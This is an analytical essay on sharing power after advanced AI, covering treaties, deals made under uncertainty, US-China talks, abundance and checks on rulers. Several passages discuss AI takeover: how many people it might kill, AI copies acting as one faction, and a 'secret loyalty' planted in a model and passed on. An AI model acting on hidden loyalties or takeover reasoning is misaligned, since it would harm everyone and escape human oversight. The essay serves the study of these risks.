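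Even one company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Forethought thinks this unlikely. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then machines that could build copies of themselves very fast. If it began with $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. Forethought expects that soon after AGI arrives, machinery will take about a year to double. It later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously.

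### Caps, transfers and minimum shares

The parties could stop their shares from drifting with a surprisingly small transfer. In the example, one party has 200 after the first year and the other has 190. If the richer one hands over 5, or 2.5% of its wealth, both have 195.

The main problem with full equality is that it gives the slower party little reason to improve. American sports leagues have had this problem when trying to help weak teams. The NBA, the main basketball league, used to give its worst teams the best chance of picking the top young players, but introduced a lottery in 1985 after complaints that teams were losing on purpose.

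A guaranteed minimum share would interfere less with competition. If neither party may fall below 10% of their combined wealth, the two can compete freely for about 43 years, after which the faster-growing one has to give up roughly 0.5% of its wealth each year. But by then it has nine times as much as its rival, which can't force it to pay and so depends on its willingness to do so. The minimum share also goes to whoever controls the slower party, and the people that party governs may receive none of it.

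A cap would take effect earlier. With at least three parties, and none allowed more than 40% of the military and computing power, the others together can always outweigh the strongest. The cap needn't apply to wealth, so a party could get as rich as it liked if it spent the money on hospitals rather than chips. Leaving wealth uncapped would work well if turning it into an army took five years, but if automated factories could do it in five weeks, the rules would have to limit the factories too.

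When only two parties share power, one of them must have at least half of it, so they can't keep each other below half. A bargain between only the United States and China would therefore have to rely on weapons that deter even a much stronger enemy, as nuclear missiles do now.

### Enforcers, copies and cartels

An enforcer strong enough to control all the parties together could also rule them unchecked. A weaker one could still be useful. If the parties have power 3, 4 and 5, an enforcer with power 6 could defeat any one of them, but the three together could defeat it. In the coalition model, however, the parties would throw it out, just as they throw out a rival with power 6.5.

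It may be better to have unarmed inspectors and leave punishment to the parties. Nobody then has to trust a single enforcer, but each party may want the others to take on the burden of punishing, and a rich cheat can try to buy off one of the parties.

Another objection is that constitutional checks depend partly on individuals being weak. James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, hoped that ambitious people would restrain one another and that a large country would have too many factions for one to dominate. This works partly because anyone who wants to take over has to recruit supporters, some of whom may refuse or warn others. An AI can copy itself, share memories among its copies and control any number of machines, so it can become a large faction without persuading anybody. Its rivals would have to notice every attempt, including any made underground or far out in space.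 A human ruler with obedient machines would have much the same advantage.

Copies of an AI system might not stay loyal to one another, since different experiences could give them different aims, and each extra copy is another that could betray the rest. Other AI systems would also have reason to resist one that tried to dominate them. But this offers little protection if the copies regularly synchronise their memories. The parties should treat such copies as a single actor and limit the total chips and energy they use, however many copies there are.

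Even if enforcement worked, the parties might use the rules to protect themselves from everyone else. They could refuse all newcomers, divide up markets and agree to return anyone who fled from one party to another. The great powers in the Concert of Europe, for example, settled many questions about smaller states among themselves. Returning runaways would especially harm people with no other leverage. Western European peasants had gained from being able to leave for towns or rival employers, and a cartel of rulers could take away that option.

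Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if competing powers are stable enough. Stability may well be necessary, but a cartel could be stable and still treat people badly. From the start, the rules would have to give people a right to leave one power and require the others to accept some of those who leave.

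### One ruler or several

Some people think it would be safer to put one person or a small group in charge. If many people had AI that could invent weapons, the world would need a defence against every weapon any of them might build. Preventing them from building these weapons could require surveillance of every laboratory and data centre, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold much of the concentrated power that dispersal was supposed to prevent.

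On this view, a secure ruler would also have fewer reasons to be cruel. Many past rulers did terrible things because they feared rivals, wanted other people's resources or received bad information. A ruler with loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Most people care somewhat about others, and centuries of safety and honest advice might strengthen that concern. One advocate guesses that a single ruler would have a 90% to 99% chance of producing good or very good results and a 1% to 10% chance of producing very bad ones.

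*How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* replies that most people would never think of asking an AI to improve their character. If a ruler had the same small chance of asking each day, they would almost certainly ask eventually. But the chance may fall as their habits become fixed. If it was 5% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance of the ruler ever asking would stay below 10%.

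Having several rulers also limits the damage one of them can do. Suppose any ruler has a 5% chance of being truly terrible. With one ruler, there is a 5% chance that everyone suffers. With five independent rulers who govern equal numbers of people, the chance that at least one is terrible rises to 23%, but the chance that all five are is about one in three million. On average, 5% of people live under a terrible ruler in either case, but with five rulers there are probably better places to flee to and someone elsewhere who could help.

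This advantage disappears if a terrible ruler can destroy the others. Managed competition would involve far fewer actors than giving everyone dangerous AI, but even a few could be too many. If each of five parties had a 0.2% chance per year of starting a war that killed everyone, the chance of such a war within a century would be 63%. To keep that total below 5%, each party's chance would have to be about 0.01% a year. Nobody knows whether inspections and deterrence could achieve that. A single ruler would avoid wars between rival states, but would still have to prevent coups and choose a successor, and a mistake in either could affect the whole world.

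## Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Rivals who don't yet know who will win have a reason to share power that the eventual winner won't have. Suppose the United States and China expect one of them to end up controlling everything, and both put China's chance at 20%. They could agree now that China will get 20% of all future resources and the United States 80%, whoever wins. On average, China gets 20% with or without the agreement. But it would probably prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth of those resources would make far more difference to it than the last fifth.

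One way to express this is to set the value of a share equal to its square root. For China, a guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. The United States gains too, since a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80. China would accept any guaranteed share above 4% and the United States any above 64%, which leaves 32% of the future for them to bargain over.

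A government that valued every extra percentage point equally would value both the guarantee and the gamble at 0.20, so it would need some other reason to sign, such as avoiding a war. A government that cared only about being the strongest would refuse, because a guaranteed 20% would be worthless to it.

The winner has to give up a great deal to keep the promise. If China wins against the odds, it has to give 80% of everything to a rival that can no longer hurt it. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, so the agreement must bind both sides before either knows the result.

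### The cost of waiting

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with governments that dislike risk even more. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner will have 10,000 and the loser 1, and both governments value every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much to each of them as a certain 100 units, so both would much rather have 5,000 each. If p is the American chance of winning, the amount left to bargain over is

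10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

These figures depend heavily on how much the governments dislike risk. If they valued resources by the square root instead, each would need about 2,550 rather than 100 to accept a deal with even odds of winning.

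Both sides should expect the amount left to bargain over to shrink over time. If the odds are even today and one side will have a 90% chance of winning next year, the amount will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead.

A country that is already ahead may still want to wait. Suppose the American chance of winning is 90% now and is equally likely to be 99% or 81% next year, and the two sides always divide the gains from a deal equally. The United States would get about 6,990 today. Next year it would get either 9,560 or 5,870, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 7,490. China would get either 440 or 4,130, which it values as much as a guaranteed 1,350. China can therefore offer the United States 8,000 today and keep 2,000, which leaves both better off than waiting.

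All of this assumes the two governments agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. Russia and Japan disagreed in a similar way before their war in 1904.

Forethought also considers deals between individuals. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does, so he promises her 30 if there is a boom and she promises him 8 if there isn't. Both are better off by their own standards. People could also bet on moral questions. Someone who would value resources far more if a particular moral theory were true could agree to receive a larger share if it is true and a smaller one if it is false. An AI that both sides trusted would judge whether the theory was true.

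### Making the promise binding

The two great powers could try to grow at the same pace, so that neither can ever win outright. They could also punish small violations as they happen. They might also need to stay vulnerable on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against nuclear attack.

A more modest agreement might cover only the resources that either side could use within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. But a country that has pulled ahead by the time of the review will demand better terms, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

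Forethought suggests that AI could make promises more binding. Each side could put an AI in charge of retaliation and instruct it to respond in proportion to the offence. Each could also install systems that would damage its own economy if its leaders broke the agreement, though its rival would have to check that the systems worked as described. The two sides could also build a joint AI-run army to enforce the treaty. In the past, everyone would have tried to capture such an army, but a jointly designed AI might be much harder to corrupt. The two could also merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy, so that conflict would do more harm to both. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of these would work, but it thinks leaders may find the best methods too strange to rely on.

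A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objects that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. That is a good reason for doubt, but an unreliable promise can still be worth having. In the square-root example, suppose China would keep its word and the United States might not. China should still sign if it sees at least a 31% chance that the United States would keep its word. If the roles were reversed, the United States would need to see at least a 47% chance that China would. These thresholds assume that signing doesn't make either side less likely to win, which might not be true if the agreement required a side to slow down or admit inspectors.

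The main argument against early deals is that people might sign before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for almost nothing, and a few insiders became extremely rich. After advanced AI, people who made a bad deal couldn't earn the money back by working.

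Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, or limiting each person's stake to, say, 10% of their future resources. Another safeguard would be to let a later AI cancel any deal that was clearly unwise from the start. A treaty between great powers would need to define "clearly unwise" narrowly, because the winner would have an incentive to claim that the treaty had been a mistake. Forethought favours deals between great powers most, although it thinks they would be the hardest to achieve.

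### Whether war would come first

A bolder hope is that AI could end military competition. The American states handed control of armed force to a federal government, but rival powers have never trusted a world body that much. They might trust an AI if they could verify that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. By then, leaders would probably rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and the same systems could negotiate a settlement and explain why it was better than fighting. A few small agreements might quickly lead to a permanent one.

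But as the stakes rise, a government that fears losing everything may attack before anyone reaches an agreement. In the earlier example of a rising state, war cost the two sides 20% of what was at stake, so only a shift in power of more than 20 percentage points would lead to an attack. If the stakes become ten times as valuable and war does the same damage, it costs only 2% of what is at stake, and a shift of three percentage points is enough.

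Higher stakes also make a settlement more valuable, but this doesn't prevent war if neither side can make a believable promise. Reliable enforcement would have to be in place before power began to shift quickly. It may well come too late, because a government can use an automated weapons factory as soon as it works, but its rivals must learn to trust a system for enforcing treaties before that system is useful.

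### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments took some first steps in 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. At a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to hold further talks on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In a crisis, such a channel might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

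The next summit, in Shenzhen in November, produced little more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

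Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

These talks fall far short of sharing power, because they don't guarantee either country any part of future resources, limit how strong either may become or provide for inspections. Trump also said that the United States was ahead and that "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A leader who believes this has a reason to hold out for better terms. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump's government tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips in the week of the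 Shenzhen summit. It also quotes Trump, who has two years left in office, telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

### Who is at the table

Even a binding agreement between the two countries could leave out everybody else. In the square-root example, a party whose chance of winning is p will settle for a share of p². A country with a 1% chance would accept 0.01% of the future, and a country with no chance has nothing to trade. Most citizens of the two great powers have no chance of winning either. The two leaders could divide everything between themselves if the machines obeyed them personally.

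Forethought compares early deals to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose fairer rules if they didn't know their position in society. It admits that the parties would be only partly ignorant of their positions. The people of Bolivia, for example, can already be fairly sure that their country won't win. Some smaller countries have more leverage because they make equipment that chip factories need. They would have to use it while the leaders still need them.

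Timing matters within a country too. Almost all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should take complete control of the government. Suppose a hundred people each had a 1% chance of doing so. By the square-root measure, an equal share of power would be worth ten times as much to each of them as the gamble. Once one of them had a 90% chance, that person would want at least 81% of the power and oppose any rule that prevented it. Today, citizens with no chance of taking over can still vote, and courts can still enforce the laws their representatives pass. Those laws could require government AI systems to follow the law, whoever is in office.

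Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became powerful enough to rule everyone. By default, the project's board would decide what the AI obeyed. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the project might become a de facto world government, able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a rival system.

Forethought tentatively suggests that several democracies should develop advanced AI in a joint project, because a company's chief executive could start ignoring the board and a single government could become authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. If votes depended on current population, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

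This would leave most of humanity without a vote. Forethought doubts that the United States would ever accept a global democracy, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% agreed. Forethought also argues that expanding representation from one ruler to a hundred million people adds far more diversity of values than expanding it from there to eight billion. That may be right, but the billions left out would still have no way to defend their own interests.

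Excluded countries might steal the AI or attack the project, so Forethought proposes giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. It doesn't explain what would make those assurances credible once the project could disarm everyone. It also wants the arrangement to be temporary, so that the members can design a better one later with AI's help. But the country that hosted the data centres might be strong enough by then to dictate the new terms, even to the other members.

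## Abundance and the cost of preserving people without power

An economy run by machines might be so productive that supporting all of humanity would cost almost nothing. Many people find this reassuring, because whoever controlled the machines would need only slight goodwill to look after everyone else. If N is the number of people, c is the yearly cost of supporting one of them and Y is world output, the share of output required is

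s = Nc/Y.

Supporting 8.2 billion people at $20,000 a year each would cost $164 trillion a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so nobody could do this today.

| World output compared with today | Output per year | Share needed to support everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $120 trillion | 137% |
| 3 times | $360 trillion | 46% |
| 10 times | $1,200 trillion | 14% |
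| 100 times | $12,000 trillion | 1.4% |
| 1,000 times | $120,000 trillion | 0.14% |

The first row looks less hopeless if we allow for lower prices in poor countries. On that basis, the United States produces 14.6% of world output, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The American economy is worth about $31 trillion, so world output is about $210 trillion. Supporting everyone at American prices would then take 78% of output today and 0.8% after a hundredfold increase.

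A hundredfold increase in output could be a long way off. It would take about 150 years at the 3.1% growth the IMF expects this year (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026), or less than seven years if output doubled every year. People might lose their wages well before output had grown that much. If it had only tripled by the time they did, supporting them would take almost half of it, which would require much more than slight goodwill.

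The calculation also treats the world as having one budget. If the American government paid only for its own 340 million people, the cost would be 0.2% of an American economy a hundred times larger than today's. Paying for everyone on Earth would take 5.3%. A government that cared much more about its citizens than about foreigners might pay only for its citizens. Private charity would need even more growth. If American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to cover a one-time payment of $500,000 to everyone on Earth.

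### Why a small share might still be too much

If world output grew a hundredfold, 1.4% of it would be more than the whole world produces now. An owner who wanted to fill the galaxy with telescopes could build a great many with that share. Someone who always has another use for money gives up 1.4% of what they want when they give up 1.4% of their fortune, however rich they are.

"Slight goodwill" can also mean two different things. One ruler might prefer people to live if it cost nothing, but choose the telescopes as soon as it cost something, and growth in output would never change that. Another might be willing to spend a thousandth of all output on keeping people alive, which would be enough to support everyone once output reached about 1,400 times today's level.

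In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that a superintelligent AI would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so much else to offer. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He might spend it on something he wanted, but his desire for it would explain the purchase far more than his wealth would.

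Selling something to the AI wouldn't solve the problem either. People would have to use the sunlight to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to European settlers and Native Americans. Trade could have benefited both, but the settlers could gain more by taking the land.

He also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power every human body, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If an AI cared about people, it could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system.

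Yudkowsky's critics agree that an AI with no goodwill would probably kill everyone, but they doubt that its goodwill would be so close to zero. A trillionth of world output is only about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting rare animals, honouring gods they don't believe in and other causes. A mind with many different motives might easily have a little concern for weaker creatures. AI also learns from human writing, and its developers reward it for treating people well.

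An AI that cared a little about people might not give them what they want. People who care about cows might still breed them into something quite different, and an AI could "improve" people in ways they would hate. It might also grant everyone's wishes without helping them foresee the results.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Running computer copies of their brains might take only a trillionth. An AI with very little goodwill might therefore choose a way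 of keeping people alive that many of them wouldn't want.

Greenblatt guesses an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that it would have such a motive and that the motive would be enough to keep them alive. A small motive could fail if the AI was impatient, was racing against others, or neglected such a minor priority. A reader replied that the chance of even a little concern was no more than 10% to 15%, and nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement.

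Even Greenblatt, who is more hopeful, expects an AI takeover to kill about half of all people on average. Many could die during the takeover because killing them might help the AI win. Supporting people could take very little of a secure ruler's resources and still be dangerous for someone fighting to become ruler.

### What changes if the ruler is human

These arguments are about AI rulers, but the arithmetic and the point that wealth can't replace concern also apply to a human ruler with obedient machines. However, a human ruler is much less likely to lack concern completely, because most people care about someone. They also know what hunger and fear are like, so a human ruler would be less likely to misunderstand what it means to look after people.

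Human rulers can also hate people, and the reasons for hatred are more obvious in human history than in AI training. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government exported grain while millions of its people starved. A ruler who wanted a particular group to suffer wouldn't feed them just because it was cheap.

Rich people and governments often leave cheap problems unsolved, even when they don't hate the people affected. Roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output, after adjusting for local prices. Reaching them is hard, especially in countries at war. Extreme poverty has fallen a great deal since 1990, but it persists partly because ending it is seldom anyone's main priority, even though many people in rich countries would like to see it end. A single ruler with millions of AI assistants would find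 it easier to organise help, but would still have to choose to.

People without power might be better off under several rulers than under one, because only one of the several would have to care about them. Redwood Research makes a similar point about AI, arguing that other powerful beings might pay an AI to spare people. If output were a hundred times today's and five rulers each controlled a fifth of it, one kind ruler could support everyone on Earth with about 7% of their share. But the other four would have to let the aid in or let people leave. A ruler might refuse in order to keep people as hostages or to prevent a rival from gaining grateful supporters.

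### How abundance makes domination easier

The same factories that make food cheap could also make force cheap. In 1989 the East German secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 people. If a machine guard cost $10,000 a year to run, assigning one to every person on Earth would take 68% of today's world output, but only 0.7% if output were a hundred times larger.

Growth could give an elite a reason to repress people even if force didn't get cheaper. In the earlier example of a country with an income of 100, the elite accepted democracy because it cost them 25 in taxes, while repression cost 30. Suppose income rises to 10,000 and voters still take a quarter, which is 2,500. If soldiers' pay has risen with everyone else's income, repression costs 3,000 and democracy is still cheaper for the elite. But if machines can do the soldiers' work for the original 30, the elite saves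 2,470 by repressing people.

A ruler with plenty of money also has less reason to negotiate. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years. He recalled it in 1640 because he couldn't pay his soldiers to fight the Scots, and its members then demanded limits on his power. If he had been able to fund the war from automated mines and factories, he could have kept governing without Parliament.

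The online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* imagines 10,000 people who own all the machines and trade only with one another. They could live very well while everyone else fended for themselves. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's interest in being paid, not from his benevolence. Once people have nothing to sell, they have to rely on benevolence, and the essay argues that this would be true even if the owners had promised to share their profits.

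Christiano disagrees in a comment beneath the essay. He argues that states collect taxes by force, so voters who tax the owners aren't relying on the owners' kindness. He thinks a democracy could remain stable after labour lost its value, provided it replaced the checks that now depend on human soldiers and officials. The essayist expects powerful people to realise gradually how much they could get away with.

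Christiano's distinction matters because the same payment can be a right or a gift. Suppose a woman receives $20,000 a year and criticises the ruler. If she can go to an independent court, she may be able to keep the money. If she can't, the ruler loses nothing by cutting her off, which could leave her without food or a home. The ruler doesn't need to arrest her, and her neighbours will probably be more careful about what they say. Kuwait's revocations of citizenship show that people can lose generous benefits along with their legal status.

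Some things, such as land, would remain scarce however much the machines produced. Earth has less than two hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice. Suppose $4,000 of each person's $20,000 pays for land, and rents rise as fast as output because rich people compete for the same places. After a hundredfold increase in output, each person would need $400,000 for land and $16,000 for everything else. Supporting everyone would then take 28% of output, compared with 1.4% in the simple calculation. Rents might rise much more slowly, but a ruler who let people stay where they were would still give up other uses for their land.

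Status and control can't become abundant in the same way. A ruler who enjoys being above everyone else would lose some of that enjoyment if others had the same rank. A ruler also can't keep the final say on whether to go to war or settle another planet if the public has it.

### Growth that damages the habitat

Machines that make people cheap to support could also make Earth too hot to live on. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If energy use grew as fast as output, and the extra energy came from nuclear fusion on Earth, a hundredfold increase in output would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A thousandfold increase would add ten times as much heat. More efficient machines would reduce the problem, and moving heavy industry into space would avoid most of it.

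A secure ruler would lose very little by waiting until industry could move to space, since the resources there would still be available a month later. A ruler with rivals might lose much more. If an economy doubles every year, a month's delay leaves it about 6% smaller than it would have been. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves it half the size. Each ruler might therefore keep building on Earth, even if they would all prefer to protect it.

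A rule that limited everyone's heat production could solve this, because nobody would fall behind by obeying it. Rulers who wanted to live on Earth would benefit from it, and it would also protect people with no power. But it wouldn't necessarily preserve those people's homes, because rulers could live comfortably in cooled cities and agree on a limit that was too high for people outside them.

A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay about dismantling the Sun for its resources, argues that even a vaguely democratic government would keep Earth habitable, because most people would want to live there in their own bodies and many would want children. The commenter worries more about a fanatical dictatorship. A human dictator would at least have personal reasons to value forests and oceans, while an AI might not.

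### Survival, comfort, freedom and a share in decisions

Keeping people alive is much easier than preserving everything they value about their lives. Survival means food, shelter and safety from being killed. Comfort adds good housing, medical care and things to enjoy. Freedom means people can speak, move, worship, raise children and organise without asking permission. A share in decisions means they can change what the government does even when the ruler disagrees.

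| What people keep | Cost to the ruler | Effect of abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, at $1,000 each | 7% of output today, 0.07% after a hundredfold increase | Makes it very cheap |
| Comfort, at $20,000 each | 137% of output today, 1.4% after a hundredfold increase | Makes it cheap, unless land or other scarce things become much more expensive |
| Freedom | Mainly the risk of opposition or dangerous behaviour | Could make it cheaper or more expensive |
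| A share in decisions | Whatever the ruler would have done differently | Does little to make it cheaper for a ruler who wants control |

Abundance could make a ruler more willing to allow freedom. A government with a machine army might let people complain and hold marches because protesters couldn't overthrow it. But it could ban marches with almost no difficulty, and might want to if it found them embarrassing. Fear of homemade weapons could lead even a kind government to watch people closely. A ruler might therefore allow harmless pleasures while forbidding independent organisations and private AI.

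A share in decisions differs from the other goods because what the ruler gives up to provide it can grow with the economy. If voters control a quarter of all output, the ruler gives up a quarter, whether output is $120 trillion or $12,000 trillion. A ruler who already had every house, painting and spaceship they could enjoy might happily let others decide what to do with half the economy. But a ruler who wanted to spread a religion across the galaxy, or just to be obeyed, would still lose something important.

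The ruler of a country of ten million people could give everyone a good house, plenty of food and excellent medical care. People could travel and spend their time as they liked, but they couldn't vote or form political parties. Most of them might be healthier and better off than most people today, and many might think they had made a good exchange. Even without political power, they would be better off than people who were starving.

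Suppose a ruler who no longer needs people's labour wants to flood their valley to cool a data centre. They can explain why their homes matter, and a considerate ruler may listen. If the ruler floods the valley anyway and offers them identical houses a thousand kilometres away, they can still live in comfort, but they have no way to stop the decision.

The people's safety would also depend on the ruler receiving accurate information. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, partly because newspapers report shortages early and governments fear losing elections. A ruler with honest AI advisers might learn about problems just as quickly, but would have less to lose by ignoring them. Local officials, or machines with badly chosen goals, might also hide failures from the ruler.

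The greatest danger could be a change of ruler. If each new ruler had a 90% chance of continuing to support the population, the chance of that support lasting through eight successions would be only 43%. If life extension let one person rule for centuries, there would be fewer successions, but people would depend on the ruler's character not changing. Even if the support cost only a thousandth of output a year, it could end because one person no longer wanted to pay for it.

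A vote would let the people of the valley object to the flooding and replace a ruler who stopped supporting them. It would protect them only if the machines that run the country obeyed the result of an election the ruler had lost.

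## Checks inside a state whose officials and soldiers are machines

In 1957 the governor of Arkansas sent the state's National Guard to keep nine Black pupils out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. The judges had no troops of their own. The pupils got in after President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort them. The court's order worked because the president chose to back it and the soldiers accepted that he could command them.

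Every court order depends on people to carry it out. A clerk has to release the money, or a jailer has to open the cell. If machines do these jobs, the effect of a court order will depend on whose instructions they have been trained to follow.

### One order in two bureaucracies

In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of people connected with Nixon's opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who agreed that Walters should do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and later gave it to Congress. If he had complied, his inspectors would still have had to open the cases, and some of them might have wondered why they were auditing so many Democrats.

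Suppose a future president gives a similar list to an AI system that runs the whole tax service and will do whatever the president asks. It could open every case within seconds and write a plausible reason for each. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that such a system could single out opponents without leaving any record of a decision to do so. The victims would keep their constitutional rights but have little evidence to take to court.

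The more people an unlawful order needs, the less likely it is that all of them will go along with it. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of quietly complying, and they decide independently. An order that needs ten people then has a 35% chance of getting past all of them, and one that needs fifty has about a 0.5% chance. If machines that always comply replace all but two of the people, the chance is 81%.

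Human officials don't decide independently whether to obey an order, because they watch what their colleagues do and a ruler can promote obedient people and dismiss the rest. Many governments have found thousands of people willing to carry out terrible orders. Copies of one AI model would be even less independent, because training that leads one copy to obey an unlawful order will probably lead the others to obey it too. But a model that reliably refused would refuse in every office that used it at once, which no human civil service has ever done.

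*Liberty by Design* lists about thirty implicit guardrails, and refusing orders is only one of them. Would-be tyrants value loyalty above all, so they often have less capable helpers, but AI could give them helpers that are both loyal and highly capable. Police can't punish every minor offence, which protects people from laws that nobody expected to be fully enforced. The slow pace of events is also a guardrail. If AI made events move ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth of change.

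Some of these guardrails have little to do with the law. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that American missiles were on their way, and reported it as a false alarm because he didn't believe it. Reporting it as genuine would have been legal, and a machine that always obeyed the law might have done so.

Human discretion can also get in the way of good government. Officials take bribes, delay policies they dislike and favour their friends. Obedient machines would do much less of this, so an elected government's lawful decisions would be more likely to take effect. Christiano's hope for democracy after labour loses its value depends on this kind of formal control becoming reliable. But the written rules about who may command whom would then have to be much better, because there would be no human subordinates to make up for mistakes in them.

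### How a small group could take over

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote a paper on AI-enabled coups, told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. Most took place outside mature democracies. He fears that AI could make this record a poor guide to the future, because an automated army would have new weaknesses and fewer people who could refuse to take part.

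A group could also take over without using the existing army. It might build its own forces, or win an election and then remove the limits on its power. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez was elected president in 1998, and he and his successor dismantled most of its checks over the next two decades.

Davidson worries most about control of the companies that develop AI. Hundreds of people now work on a leading model, and any of them might notice if someone tried to make it serve a private purpose. If AI did the research instead, the person in charge might need none of them. They could give the next model a "secret loyalty", so that it seemed to respect the law but really served that person. If that model then helped train later ones, it might pass the loyalty on.

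Davidson's argument is weaker if several companies stay close to the frontier, though he thinks high development costs and the speed of automated research could leave one company far ahead. A private army would also be hard to hide. If a company started building thousands of armed robots, the government would have the right and a very strong reason to stop it. But if the government had already automated its own army for good reasons, that army would look the same on the day before a coup as it had before.

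### Machines that put the law above their commander

Soldiers have a duty to refuse certain unlawful orders, even when the orders come from the president. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar duty for AI working for the government. The AI would normally do what its boss asked but refuse to break a core set of laws that protect people's basic rights and the political system.

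O'Keefe and his colleagues contrast an AI that treats the law as binding with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan discuss an example from the Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but prison would not deter a machine. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers punishments designed for machines, such as destroying them or confiscating their assets, but finds many difficulties. A machine that treated the law as binding would obey it without the threat of punishment.

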